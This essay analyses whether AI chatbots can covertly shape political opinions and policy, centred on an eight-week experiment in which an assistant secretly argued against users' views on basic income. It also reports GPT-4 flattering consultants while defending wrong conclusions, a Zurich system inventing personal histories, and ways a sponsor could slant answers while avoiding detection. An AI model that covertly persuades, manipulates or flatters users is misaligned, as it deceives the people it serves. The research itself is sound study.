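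A few months earlier, *New Scientist* had used a freedom of information request to get the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked it to explain scientific terms and to suggest podcasts to appear on. He had also asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT had listed ten reasons, including concerns about regulation and a lack of government support. His department said he did not use the tool as a substitute for advice from officials. OpenAI sells AI to businesses, so Kyle was asking an interested party for policy advice, perhaps without thinking of it that way. There is no sign that OpenAI had slanted the answer, and a neutral expert might have listed the same reasons.

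Chatbots can play a more direct role when they are used to draft laws. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a law that would stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. He presented the text to his colleagues unchanged, without telling them where it came from, and they passed it unanimously. Rosário later revealed its origin and said the council would not have considered it if they had known. Although he chose the policy himself, the case shows that a chatbot's unedited wording can become law, and the wording of a law decides who qualifies, who pays and what counts as an exception.

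Having a person check a chatbot's work is the usual safeguard proposed against slanted advice, but the chatbot may defend its conclusion even when it is wrong. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and tried to check its answers. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 often defended it with more figures. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and described how careful it had been, but kept to its conclusion, including when that conclusion was wrong.

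Nobody had told GPT-4 to promote a brand, and a chatbot with a sponsor could presumably defend its advice at least as persistently. The consultants were also professionals answering a particular question, roughly as a minister's adviser would be. But a catalogue of GPT-4's replies doesn't show how many consultants changed their recommendation because of them, and later models may behave differently. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look again at the evidence and sources usually gives a better answer. This may be compatible with GPT-4's replies to the consultants, because a chatbot that searches again can find something new, while one that only has to justify its answer can just produce more reasons for it.

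The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, and organisations to have one AI system criticise another's work. This helps most if the two systems come from different companies, because two copies of one model may have the same slant. An official could also show the chatbot's answer to the adviser most likely to disagree with it, which costs nothing and works even if every AI company has the same interest.

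Almost nobody has measured whether any of this changes policy. The experiments used members of the public, made-up budgets and e-books, and the consultants were analysing a fictional company. A direct test would give some officials' staff a slanted assistant and others a neutral one, then compare their briefings or the decisions that followed, but few governments would agree to that. A weaker test would compare the wording of bills with the answers that popular chatbots gave on the same subjects at the time, but officials and chatbots often draw on the same reports, so similar wording would prove little. Officials' conversations with chatbots would be better evidence. Kyle's became public only because a journalist asked for them, and when an official uses a private account, the company that runs the chatbot may have the only other record.

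## An eight-week test of a chatbot that argued covertly

The experiments with slanted writing assistants and shopping chatbots gave people a task, made sure they encountered the slant, and measured its effect almost immediately. A company secretly steering its customers would have to work with whatever they asked about, and the effect would have to last until it mattered. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla came closest to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026. They built an AI assistant, let American voters use it for everyday purposes, and had it covertly argue against some of the voters' opinions.

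### How the experiment worked

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up, fewer than one in a thousand. The chatbot had the usual features of a commercial one, such as web search, voice and saved conversations. By default it ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but users could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. People had about four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and their ratings of it and trust in it rose during that time.

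The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- **Covert persuasion** (1,422 people). For eight weeks the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on one issue.
- **Control** (1,106 people). The assistant had no such instruction. The final survey included a chat on a neutral topic.
- **One overt conversation** (632 people). The assistant had no hidden instruction, but the final survey included a chat with an AI that argued openly against the user's view.

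The issue was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money and few people have fixed views on it. The assistant argued against a basic income with 903 people, nearly all of whom supported it, and for it with 519 people, nearly all of whom opposed it.

The hidden instruction let the assistant bring up basic income only when the conversation already touched on a related subject, such as taxes or automation. The assistant could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The researchers had told all participants that they might encounter persuasive information, but not that the assistant would take a side on basic income.

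### What eight weeks achieved

By the end, the covert group had moved towards the assistant's side by 0.034 SD (95% range 0.000 to 0.069). One overt conversation moved people about ten times as much, by 0.358 SD (0.305 to 0.412). On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert effect comes to about 1 percentage point and the overt effect to about 21.

The covert effect is barely statistically significant. The researchers had planned a one-sided test, which checks only for movement towards the assistant's side. In a standard two-sided test, the result would be borderline, so the true effect could be close to zero. The upper end of the range is more informative, because it indicates that the covert effect is probably no larger than about a fifth of the overt one.

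The comparison slightly favors overt persuasion because the researchers measured its effect immediately after the conversation, while someone in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. If the overt effect fell to about 40% of its initial size after a month, as in the large British study of 2025, it would be about 0.14 SD, still four times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

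### Why covert argument did so little

Kalla had already studied the likely reasons. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments almost guarantee the first step.

#### Few people received the message

Participants had an average of about 64 conversations during the eight weeks. Roughly 18 of those contained an opening, where the user wrote something that could have led the assistant to bring up basic income. The assistant took up only 11% of the openings, or about two per person, and it argued its assigned side in an average of just 1.2 conversations per person. It mentioned basic income in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mention the subject.

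Midway through, the researchers added a lead story to the assistant's daily news digest and a set of suggested questions, both chosen partly to create more openings for persuasion. All three groups saw them. Most other political subjects would have offered fewer openings. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

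Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, had warned that AI's skill at persuasion might be hard to turn into real-world influence. Shortly before the experiment appeared, Tadepalli argued that the persuasion measured in studies had not shown up outside them. One reason could be that AI has few opportunities to persuade people outside studies.

#### The message did little to those who received it

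If rarity were the only problem, people who did receive the message should have moved about as much as people in the overt conversation. The researchers could not simply compare those the assistant reached with those it missed, because people who talk about money a lot may differ in other ways. Instead, they divided the intent-to-treat effect, the average for the whole covert group, by the share of people whom the hidden instruction had caused to receive an argument:

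effect on those reached = effect on the whole group ÷ extra share reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The method assumes that the instruction could affect only people who got an argument for the assigned side. If a neutral mention of basic income also moved some people, the effect on those who got such an argument was even smaller.

The researchers' more exact figure is 0.068 SD, with a range from 0.000 to 0.136. If those people had moved by 0.36 SD, as in the overt conversation, the whole covert group would have moved by about 0.18 SD, more than five times as much as it did, so rarity can't fully explain the smaller effect.

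The assistant also had little space to make its case. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Someone who asks for help with a household budget may read one sentence about basic income and carry on with the budget. In the overt chat, people could say what bothered them about the policy and get an answer.

Length alone doesn't explain the gap. If persuasion were proportional to the number of words, one passing mention would have about a quarter of the overt effect, or 0.09 SD. But people who received any argument received it in two or three conversations on average, and their opinions still moved by less than 0.09 SD. The models were capable of larger effects. In a separate test with 1,000 people before the launch, a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with the DeepSeek model and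 0.82 SD with Claude.

More persuasive conversations did not visibly increase the effect either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would offer the assistant the most openings. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations each and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because if every persuasive conversation had added the same small amount, the top third would have been ahead by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment could easily have missed.

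#### The effect may have faded within days

| Who is counted | Effect (SD) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the covert group | 0.034 | 0.000 to 0.069 |
| People the argument reached | 0.068 | 0.000 to 0.136 |
| The same, with an opening in the week before the survey | 0.087 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| The same, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| One overt conversation | 0.358 | 0.305 to 0.412 |

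Among people who had given the assistant a chance to make its case in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was about twice as large as in the full sample. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may be unusual in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with other studies' findings that persuasive effects fade. If the effect does fade this way, eight weeks of hints achieve little more than the last few days of them, and a sponsor would do best to start shortly before a vote.

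### Whether users trusted the assistant and noticed the slant

Slanted advice is supposed to work because people trust the tool, but the overall effect in this experiment was too small to show whether trust mattered. People who had said beforehand that they trusted the assistant moved by 0.060 SD, and everyone else moved by 0.021 SD. If trust made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time (p = 0.38), so the results are consistent with trust tripling the effect or not changing it.

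The evidence that people sensed the attempt to persuade them is firmer. Compared with the control group, people in the covert group agreed more that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.120 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it (by 0.113 SD each). These differences are small, a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, but they are more than three times the size of the shift in opinion the assistant produced.

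Covert persuasion also aroused about as much suspicion as overt persuasion, relative to how much it changed opinions. The overt chat raised people's sense that the AI was trying to persuade them by 1.55 SD and moved their opinions by 0.36 SD. In both cases, suspicion rose about four times as much as opinion moved. The covert figures are imprecise, so the true ratio could be quite different, but the researchers had not found a way to influence people without arousing suspicion.

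It is less clear that this suspicion would harm a company much. The covert group said they trusted the assistant about as much as the other groups did, and they sent about as many messages. But all participants earned $4 for each week in which they held ten conversations, which gave them a reason to stay. Customers of a commercial chatbot don't have that incentive and can switch to a competitor within minutes.

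A company could have its chatbot push harder, but users would probably like it less. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led to a covert mention and had the same model answer them again under the overt instruction. They scored both sets of replies with a separate model trained to predict which replies people prefer. The covert reply scored higher 80% of the time when the overt one brought up basic income, and the scores were about the same when it didn't. No real users judged these replies, so the scores are only a rough guide to how users would react.

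Outsiders could also detect a chatbot like this one. If it brought up basic income in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, a tester who held 100 of them would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one mention. A single mention wouldn't be suspicious, but a tester who asked an earlier version of the chatbot the same questions could see that the mentions were new. A chatbot that argued its position less often would be harder to detect, but it would also reach fewer people.

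### The side study on social media

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a nine-day trial on the same platform and found a much larger effect. From 21 to 29 July 2026, they randomly assigned 4,423 participants to one of two versions of the assistant. If the user brought up social media, one version argued that it is good for mental health, while the other gave both sides. Neither version revealed its instructions.

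In a survey during the trial, people with the one-sided version were 0.17 SD more favourable to social media (range roughly 0.10 to 0.25). The effect was five times that of the main experiment and appeared in about a week. Three weeks later the gap was 0.10 SD, and it stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for about another five weeks, although most of those later results were not statistically significant on their own. About nine weeks after the trial, it had fallen to 0.03 SD.

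Several things may explain the difference. In the trial, the assistant waited for users to raise the subject and could then make a full case, whereas in the main experiment it had only a sentence or two in a conversation about something else. The researchers also had the trial assistant steer web searches towards evidence of benefits and feature those sources in its answers. The effect came mainly from two statements: that too much social media harms young people's mental health, and that scientists agree it is harmful. People may readily accept an assistant's account of what scientists think. Users' support for banning children under 16 from social media did not change significantly.

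The trial is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the researchers had not registered a plan in advance and did not include a group with an ordinary assistant. Some of the gap could have arisen because the balanced version told people about harms they hadn't considered. Even so, the result makes it hard to conclude that covert persuasion by chatbots has little effect in general. Slanting the answer to someone's question looks more promising for a sponsor than slipping an argument into an unrelated conversation.

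### How often people bring up politics

A chatbot that waits to be asked about politics can influence only the people who ask. The best data on how many do comes from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

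Other counts are similar. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that about half a percent of conversations in data Anthropic released for April and May 2026 were mainly about politics, about the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of these political conversations produced an explanation, and 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. On the assistant that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterm elections.

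Measuring politics as a share of conversations can make it seem rarer than it is in people's lives. At Claude's September rates, someone who had 64 conversations in eight weeks, as the average participant did, would have three or four that touched on politics. Three such people would together have about one conversation on elections or voting. A company that slanted only answers about an election would miss most users, but one that slanted all answers about public policy could reach a large share of them. The broader slant would also give auditors many more answers to check.

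The rates also rise sharply near elections. In 2024, Anthropic found that less than 1% of Claude conversations were about elections, but their number rose sharply just before the American presidential election. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. The general election had a far bigger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, around ten times the September share.

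Velez and colleagues had only the September figures when they argued that such conversations are rare. The later figures weaken their argument, because people ask most often shortly before they vote, when an answer's effect has the least time to fade. Even on Election Day, most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. But they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in contests that get little attention, such as judicial races and ballot measures, where people are probably also least vigilant.

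It is hard to say whether the people who ask are easy to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect them to be unusually interested in politics, and such people tend to have the firmest opinions. But someone with a firm opinion about a judge has little reason to ask a chatbot about that judge. The people who ask could be politically engaged and still lack firm opinions on what they ask about, if they ask mostly about contests they haven't followed. Claude's users may also differ from those of larger chatbots.

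### What a real company could do differently

Some features of the experiment probably made the covert effect larger than a company would get. People's views on basic income are easy to change, since politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. A company trying to change minds about abortion or a well-known candidate would face firmer opinions and, at least for abortion, fewer opportunities. Payment kept people talking to the assistant, and the added news stories and suggested questions gave it more chances to speak. The sample was also unusual, with about half registered as Democrats and only one in six as Republicans.

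Other features of the test probably made the effect smaller. The researchers limited the assistant to brief mentions to avoid suspicion, and it used only one in ten openings. It had only an added instruction, whereas a company could train a model to recognise openings more reliably and choose the most persuasive wording. In the British study, though, training for persuasion added little to commercial models. A company could also give its chatbot slanted sources, which the main experiment did not do, and would have years to win users' trust instead of four weeks. The researchers' notice about persuasive information may also have made participants warier, as general warnings did in other experiments.

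The researchers tested the most obvious version of the threat, in which someone at a company adds one secret instruction to a chatbot that millions of people already use. This had an effect of about one point, which could still decide a very close vote. They did not test what would happen if a company combined the side study's methods with better training and waited for the last week of a campaign.

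The eight-week test also didn't measure what a chatbot could do with users who already agree with it, because the assistant always argued against the user's own view, except with a small number of neutral people. A real sponsor would also talk to its supporters, who provided most of the extra signatures in the petition experiments.

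## From changed opinions to political results

A leading actor needs votes, rules and contracts to go its way, and changing opinions is only a step towards that. How far a campaign gets depends on four numbers multiplied together:

people moved = people contacted × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect left when they decide

If one of these numbers is tiny, the result will be small even if the others are large.

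### How many people a campaign could move

A million texts lead to between 1,700 and 3,400 long conversations at the reply rates Tadepalli reports for one midterm campaign. If each had the 21-point effect of the overt conversation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the campaign would move about 360 to 710 people. If 40% of the effect remained a month later, as in the large British study, the number would fall to between 140 and 290. If the vote were half a year away and only 15% remained, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' later follow-up, it would be roughly 50 to 100.

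This calculation makes several assumptions:

- Voters who stay engaged react like people paid to take part in a study. In reality some will already be supporters, whom the campaign can't win over again.
- Voters who reply but soon stop do not move at all. If they moved by 2 points, that would add about 300 people.
- The subject is as easy to change minds about as basic income. Most voters have firmer views about parties and candidates.
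- Nobody argues the other side, although a rival campaign would probably contact some of the same people.
- A survey answer is as good as a vote.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Velez and colleagues got the 21-point figure by treating a survey question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical ballot proposal and counting neutral answers as votes against. Someone who moves from "neutral" to "support" may still stay at home on polling day. In an election for office, voters choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues, so a new opinion on one issue will often not change a person's vote.

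An average effect can also hide whose opinions changed. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) criticises the field for treating persuasion mostly as a short-term change in survey answers. It draws on transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Resistance was especially important among the people most invested in a theory, and some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive. If the people who resist also campaign, donate and always vote, the average overstates the political effect.

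A popular assistant could reach far more people than texts do. If covert persuasion moved ten million users by 1 point, as in the eight-week experiment, it would move 100,000 people. The 1-point figure already averages in users who never saw the argument, so it applies to all ten million. But the plausible range runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from 160,000 people moving away from the promoted position to 370,000 moving toward it. That range includes zero, so there could be no effect on votes. The estimate also assumes that every user votes. If only 60% did, the best guess would be 60,000.

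Where those people live matters as much as how many there are. Roughly 150 million Americans vote in a presidential election, so 100,000 people are less than a tenth of a percent of voters. If they were spread evenly across the 435 districts of the House of Representatives, there would be about 230 in each, enough to change the result only in an exceptionally close race.

### The cost of persuading one voter

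Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot and with adverts. Their chatbots, which used two Claude models from 2024 and 2025, were about as persuasive as videos when people had agreed to pay attention. In one experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The increase was about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 a month later.

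Outside a survey, viewers can look away from an advert. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in ordinary life. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate them. At 1%, a 5-point effect shrinks to 0.05 points, so an advert would persuade one viewer in 2,000. If each showing costs 5 cents, persuading one voter costs $100.

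For the chatbots, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to and assumed that one in twenty conversations would produce a lasting change.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Facebook's parent company, Meta, inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta adverts that also offered $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay | $2.39 | $48 |

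*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives nearly the same range, $48 to $75, for the published version of the study. The AI accounted for only about 5 cents of the cost of each conversation on Meta, and almost all the rest was spent on getting someone to talk.

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the calculation assumes that chatbots keep all of the effect measured in a survey, while adverts keep 1%. If adverts keep 14%, as the median expert expected, they cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. If the chatbot also keeps only 14%, it costs about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

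The discount for the chatbot should probably be smaller than for the adverts, because people who type a reply are at least paying attention, but it should not be zero. Chen and colleagues noticed that people recruited on Meta seemed less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than those on Prolific. They also counted a conversation if the person made a single statement. Of the 102 people who did so after the offer of $1, only 73 made a second one.

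Newer models would lower the cost per persuaded voter. If a conversation started with a 21-point effect and 40% of it lasted, the cost would be $28 to $44, before adjusting for any weaker effect in ordinary life. This again assumes that basic income is a typical issue.

Finding enough people could be a bigger problem than price. Prolific has around 110,000 active American users, enough for about 5,500 votes. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the paid advert to 130 million people on Meta would produce 57,000 votes, while a month of YouTube adverts would reach 42 million people and produce 21,000. That works out at about 440 votes per million people on Meta and 500 on YouTube, so the chatbot does almost as well. However, the YouTube figure again uses the lowest expert estimate, and the median estimate would give 7,000 per million.

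This method of calculating costs doesn't apply to a company that owns a popular assistant, because the company doesn't have to buy attention. Its main loss would be customers who notice the slant and leave. If a covert campaign changed the opinions of one user in a hundred and drove away one in a hundred, the company would lose a customer for every opinion it changed.

### Little sign of AI persuasion in 2026

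Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder. The texting example supports the point about attention. One in every 300 to 600 of the million texts leads to a long conversation, while about one in five of those conversations changes an opinion.

Tadepalli looked for evidence that AI had influenced the 2026 midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and Republicans lost badly. Tadepalli reports that the campaigns acknowledged the adverts weren't very effective. The polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI had changed many minds, one might expect the polls to have partly missed a late swing towards Republicans.

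A year earlier, *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that mostly one party would use AI, and that this could give it a systematic advantage if the technology worked even partly as well as promised. Spending on adverts was as one-sided as predicted, but no advantage is visible in the result.

This is good evidence against AI adverts moving the national vote by several points, but weak evidence about smaller effects. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Republicans might have done worse without the adverts. Polls also include anyone the adverts have already persuaded, so only persuasion in the last days would make a party beat its polls. A four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect.

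The adverts were also a poor test of what makes AI persuasive in experiments. AI can make an advert cheaper to produce, but viewers can't ask the advert questions or raise objections and get answers, as they can with a chatbot. Some Democratic campaigns used chatbots, so the election did not compare a party that used AI with one that didn't.

Campaigns also use AI in ways that voters never see. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans using Aaru, a platform that simulates groups of voters, to predict how people will respond to an advert. Another platform, MiroFish, uses simulated people to forecast how events such as the end of the Iran war might affect voters. A campaign could use these tools to choose a better message for a human to deliver, and nothing in the message would show that AI had helped.

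*AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) warned that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later. It cited as a precedent Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which publicly dismissed data-driven campaigning while relying heavily on digital adverts and Cambridge Analytica. The example also shows that a secret method isn't necessarily powerful, since Cambridge Analytica probably exaggerated what it could do.

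Tadepalli's other main evidence is the record of foreign influence operations. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, from 2024, scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. Bogus Bylines and Dark Clark have since scored higher, but they used forged documents and had help from editors and a politician. They are therefore better evidence that human intermediaries are effective than that AI text is persuasive.

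The operations that investigators expose may be the least effective ones, so studying them could understate what hidden campaigns achieve. Election results avoid this problem for large campaigns, because a hidden campaign that moved millions of votes would affect the result whether or not anyone caught it. They don't help with a campaign that moves a few thousand votes, or one aimed at a rule that never comes up in an election.

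### A position between the experiments and the sceptics

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) accepts the experimental results but gives more weight to the lack of visible effects outside experiments, so it ranks current AI below an ordinary professional at persuasion overall. This ranking covers much more than winning an argument in a chat, including building relationships and directing people's attention. An AI could beat champion debaters in typed conversations and still be worse than a competent union organiser at getting people to a meeting.

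Linch also points out that experiments can underestimate how persuasive AI is. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments of the kind people post on r/changemyview, and GPT-4o's did better than about 78% of the human ones. When the Zurich researchers used AI on the real forum, it did better than about 98% of users. These figures measure different things, since the first comes from ratings and the second from posters who said they had reconsidered. The Zurich system also invented personal histories, but a dishonest sponsor could do the same, so Linch considers the unethical experiment more realistic.

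In a later essay, Linch adds that jobs built around persuasion seem to have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work, far more slowly than software engineering. If AI were already as good as professionals at most of these jobs, employers should be using it more. Adoption is a useful check because companies can count sales, whereas nobody can count the opinions changed by an anonymous post. But adoption could also be slow because some customers dislike dealing with a machine and much selling happens face to face.

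Tadepalli and Linch disagree less than their headlines suggest. Tadepalli considers only messages that directly communicate information and opinions, and excludes cases such as an AI manipulating the recommendations on a platform it controls. The sceptical case is therefore strongest for texts, adverts and fake accounts. It is little help in judging how much influence the owner of a popular tool could have. The best evidence on that is the eight-week experiment and its side study on social media.

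### When a small shift is enough

George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 because he won Florida by 537 votes. Even the texting campaign in the example might have changed that result.

But the sponsor has to be involved in a contest close enough to swing, and usually can't tell in advance which one that will be. Suppose it takes sides in many referendums whose results would otherwise be spread evenly between 40% and 60% support. A one-point shift would change the result in one out of twenty. That might satisfy a sponsor that wants a few friendly outcomes somewhere, but not one that needs to stop a particular bill. Polls help it find close contests, but everyone else can use them too, to decide where to spend money and look for interference.

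Persuading a few officials may be easier than persuading many voters. Suppose seven members of a twelve-person board oppose a rule, and a hidden campaign gives each of them a 10% chance of switching sides. If they decide independently, the chance that at least two switch, enough to pass the rule, is about 15%. No campaign of a million texts would have such good odds in a typical election. But the 10% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. Officials may also be harder to persuade because they hear from lobbyists and colleagues who know the subject, and because they may have made promises to their voters.

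More capable AI would help some of these routes more than others. In the texting example, even a system that persuaded everyone who stayed in the conversation would move at most 3,400 people out of a million. Raising the effect from 21 points to 100 would multiply the result by less than five, while raising the reply rate from 1.7% to 17% would multiply it by ten if the new repliers were as interested as the old ones. Future systems could therefore increase their influence most by giving people a reason to talk to them, as a companion or a very good adviser does.

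Velez and colleagues expect opportunities for persuasion to grow as people use chatbots in more parts of their lives, including during elections. If so, the sceptics' evidence from 2026 will become less relevant even if AI gets no better at arguing. But people who choose to talk to a system every day already have some trust in it, so this would be a poor example of influence without a trusted source.

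### Whether hiding saves time

A hidden sponsor doesn't have to earn trust, but may have to build a front or an audience instead. Several exposed campaigns give a rough idea of how long that takes and how long the sponsor stays hidden.

| Campaign | What the sponsor used | Time until exposure | What it had by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenet Media | Paid commentators who already had audiences | 10 months after launch | About 16 million YouTube views |
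| Bogus Bylines | Invented journalists and real editors | 15 months after the first known article | Almost 100 published articles |
| International Burke Institute | A new website and borrowed names | About 18 months after registering the site | Few views for typical posts |
| Video accusing James Talarico | A stolen identity and a social media account | About a day | More than 850,000 views |

These campaigns all came to light, so a typical one probably stays secret for longer. How quickly a campaign gets going seems to depend mainly on whether someone else already has the audience. With RT's money, Tenet was running within about a month, while the Burke Institute had to attract its own readers.

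The owner of a popular assistant can add a hidden instruction within minutes, but the message spreads slowly. In the eight-week experiment, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income after five weeks. Changes to the platform then helped raise the share to 60%, which Velez and colleagues estimate would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks. They also asked one question about basic income every week, and found no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys and no clear sign of one building up. If opinions drift back within days or weeks, the first people reached may have returned to their old views before the last ones hear the argument. A longer campaign would then reach more people without greatly increasing the number persuaded at any one time.

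By comparison, average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks of ordinary use before the covert persuasion began. The participants were paid, and the tool came from university researchers. Trusting a tool to plan a trip is also different from trusting its owner on regulation. A company with a record of broken promises might need years to win that kind of trust.

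A sponsor can also speak openly while people still distrust it, which takes little time to prepare. DiGiuseppe and Robison's result suggests that the sponsor would keep most of its effect on people who listened. The group behind the openly labelled Wisconsin chatbot decided to use it after seeing how many voters were undecided less than two months before the election, according to Wisconsin Public Radio, and still texted more than a million people. Hiding the sponsor's role is faster than earning trust, but no faster than speaking openly. It makes more sense when people would refuse to listen to the sponsor at all, or when its involvement would itself turn them against the proposal, as it might if an AI company campaigned openly against AI regulation.

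A fast hidden campaign works best when it is exposed after the decision, as happened with the comments on gas heaters in Southern California. How much exposure then harms the sponsor depends partly on whether anyone can undo the decision. A board can reconsider the heater rules at a later meeting, but a county that has approved a data centre will have much more trouble removing it once it is running.
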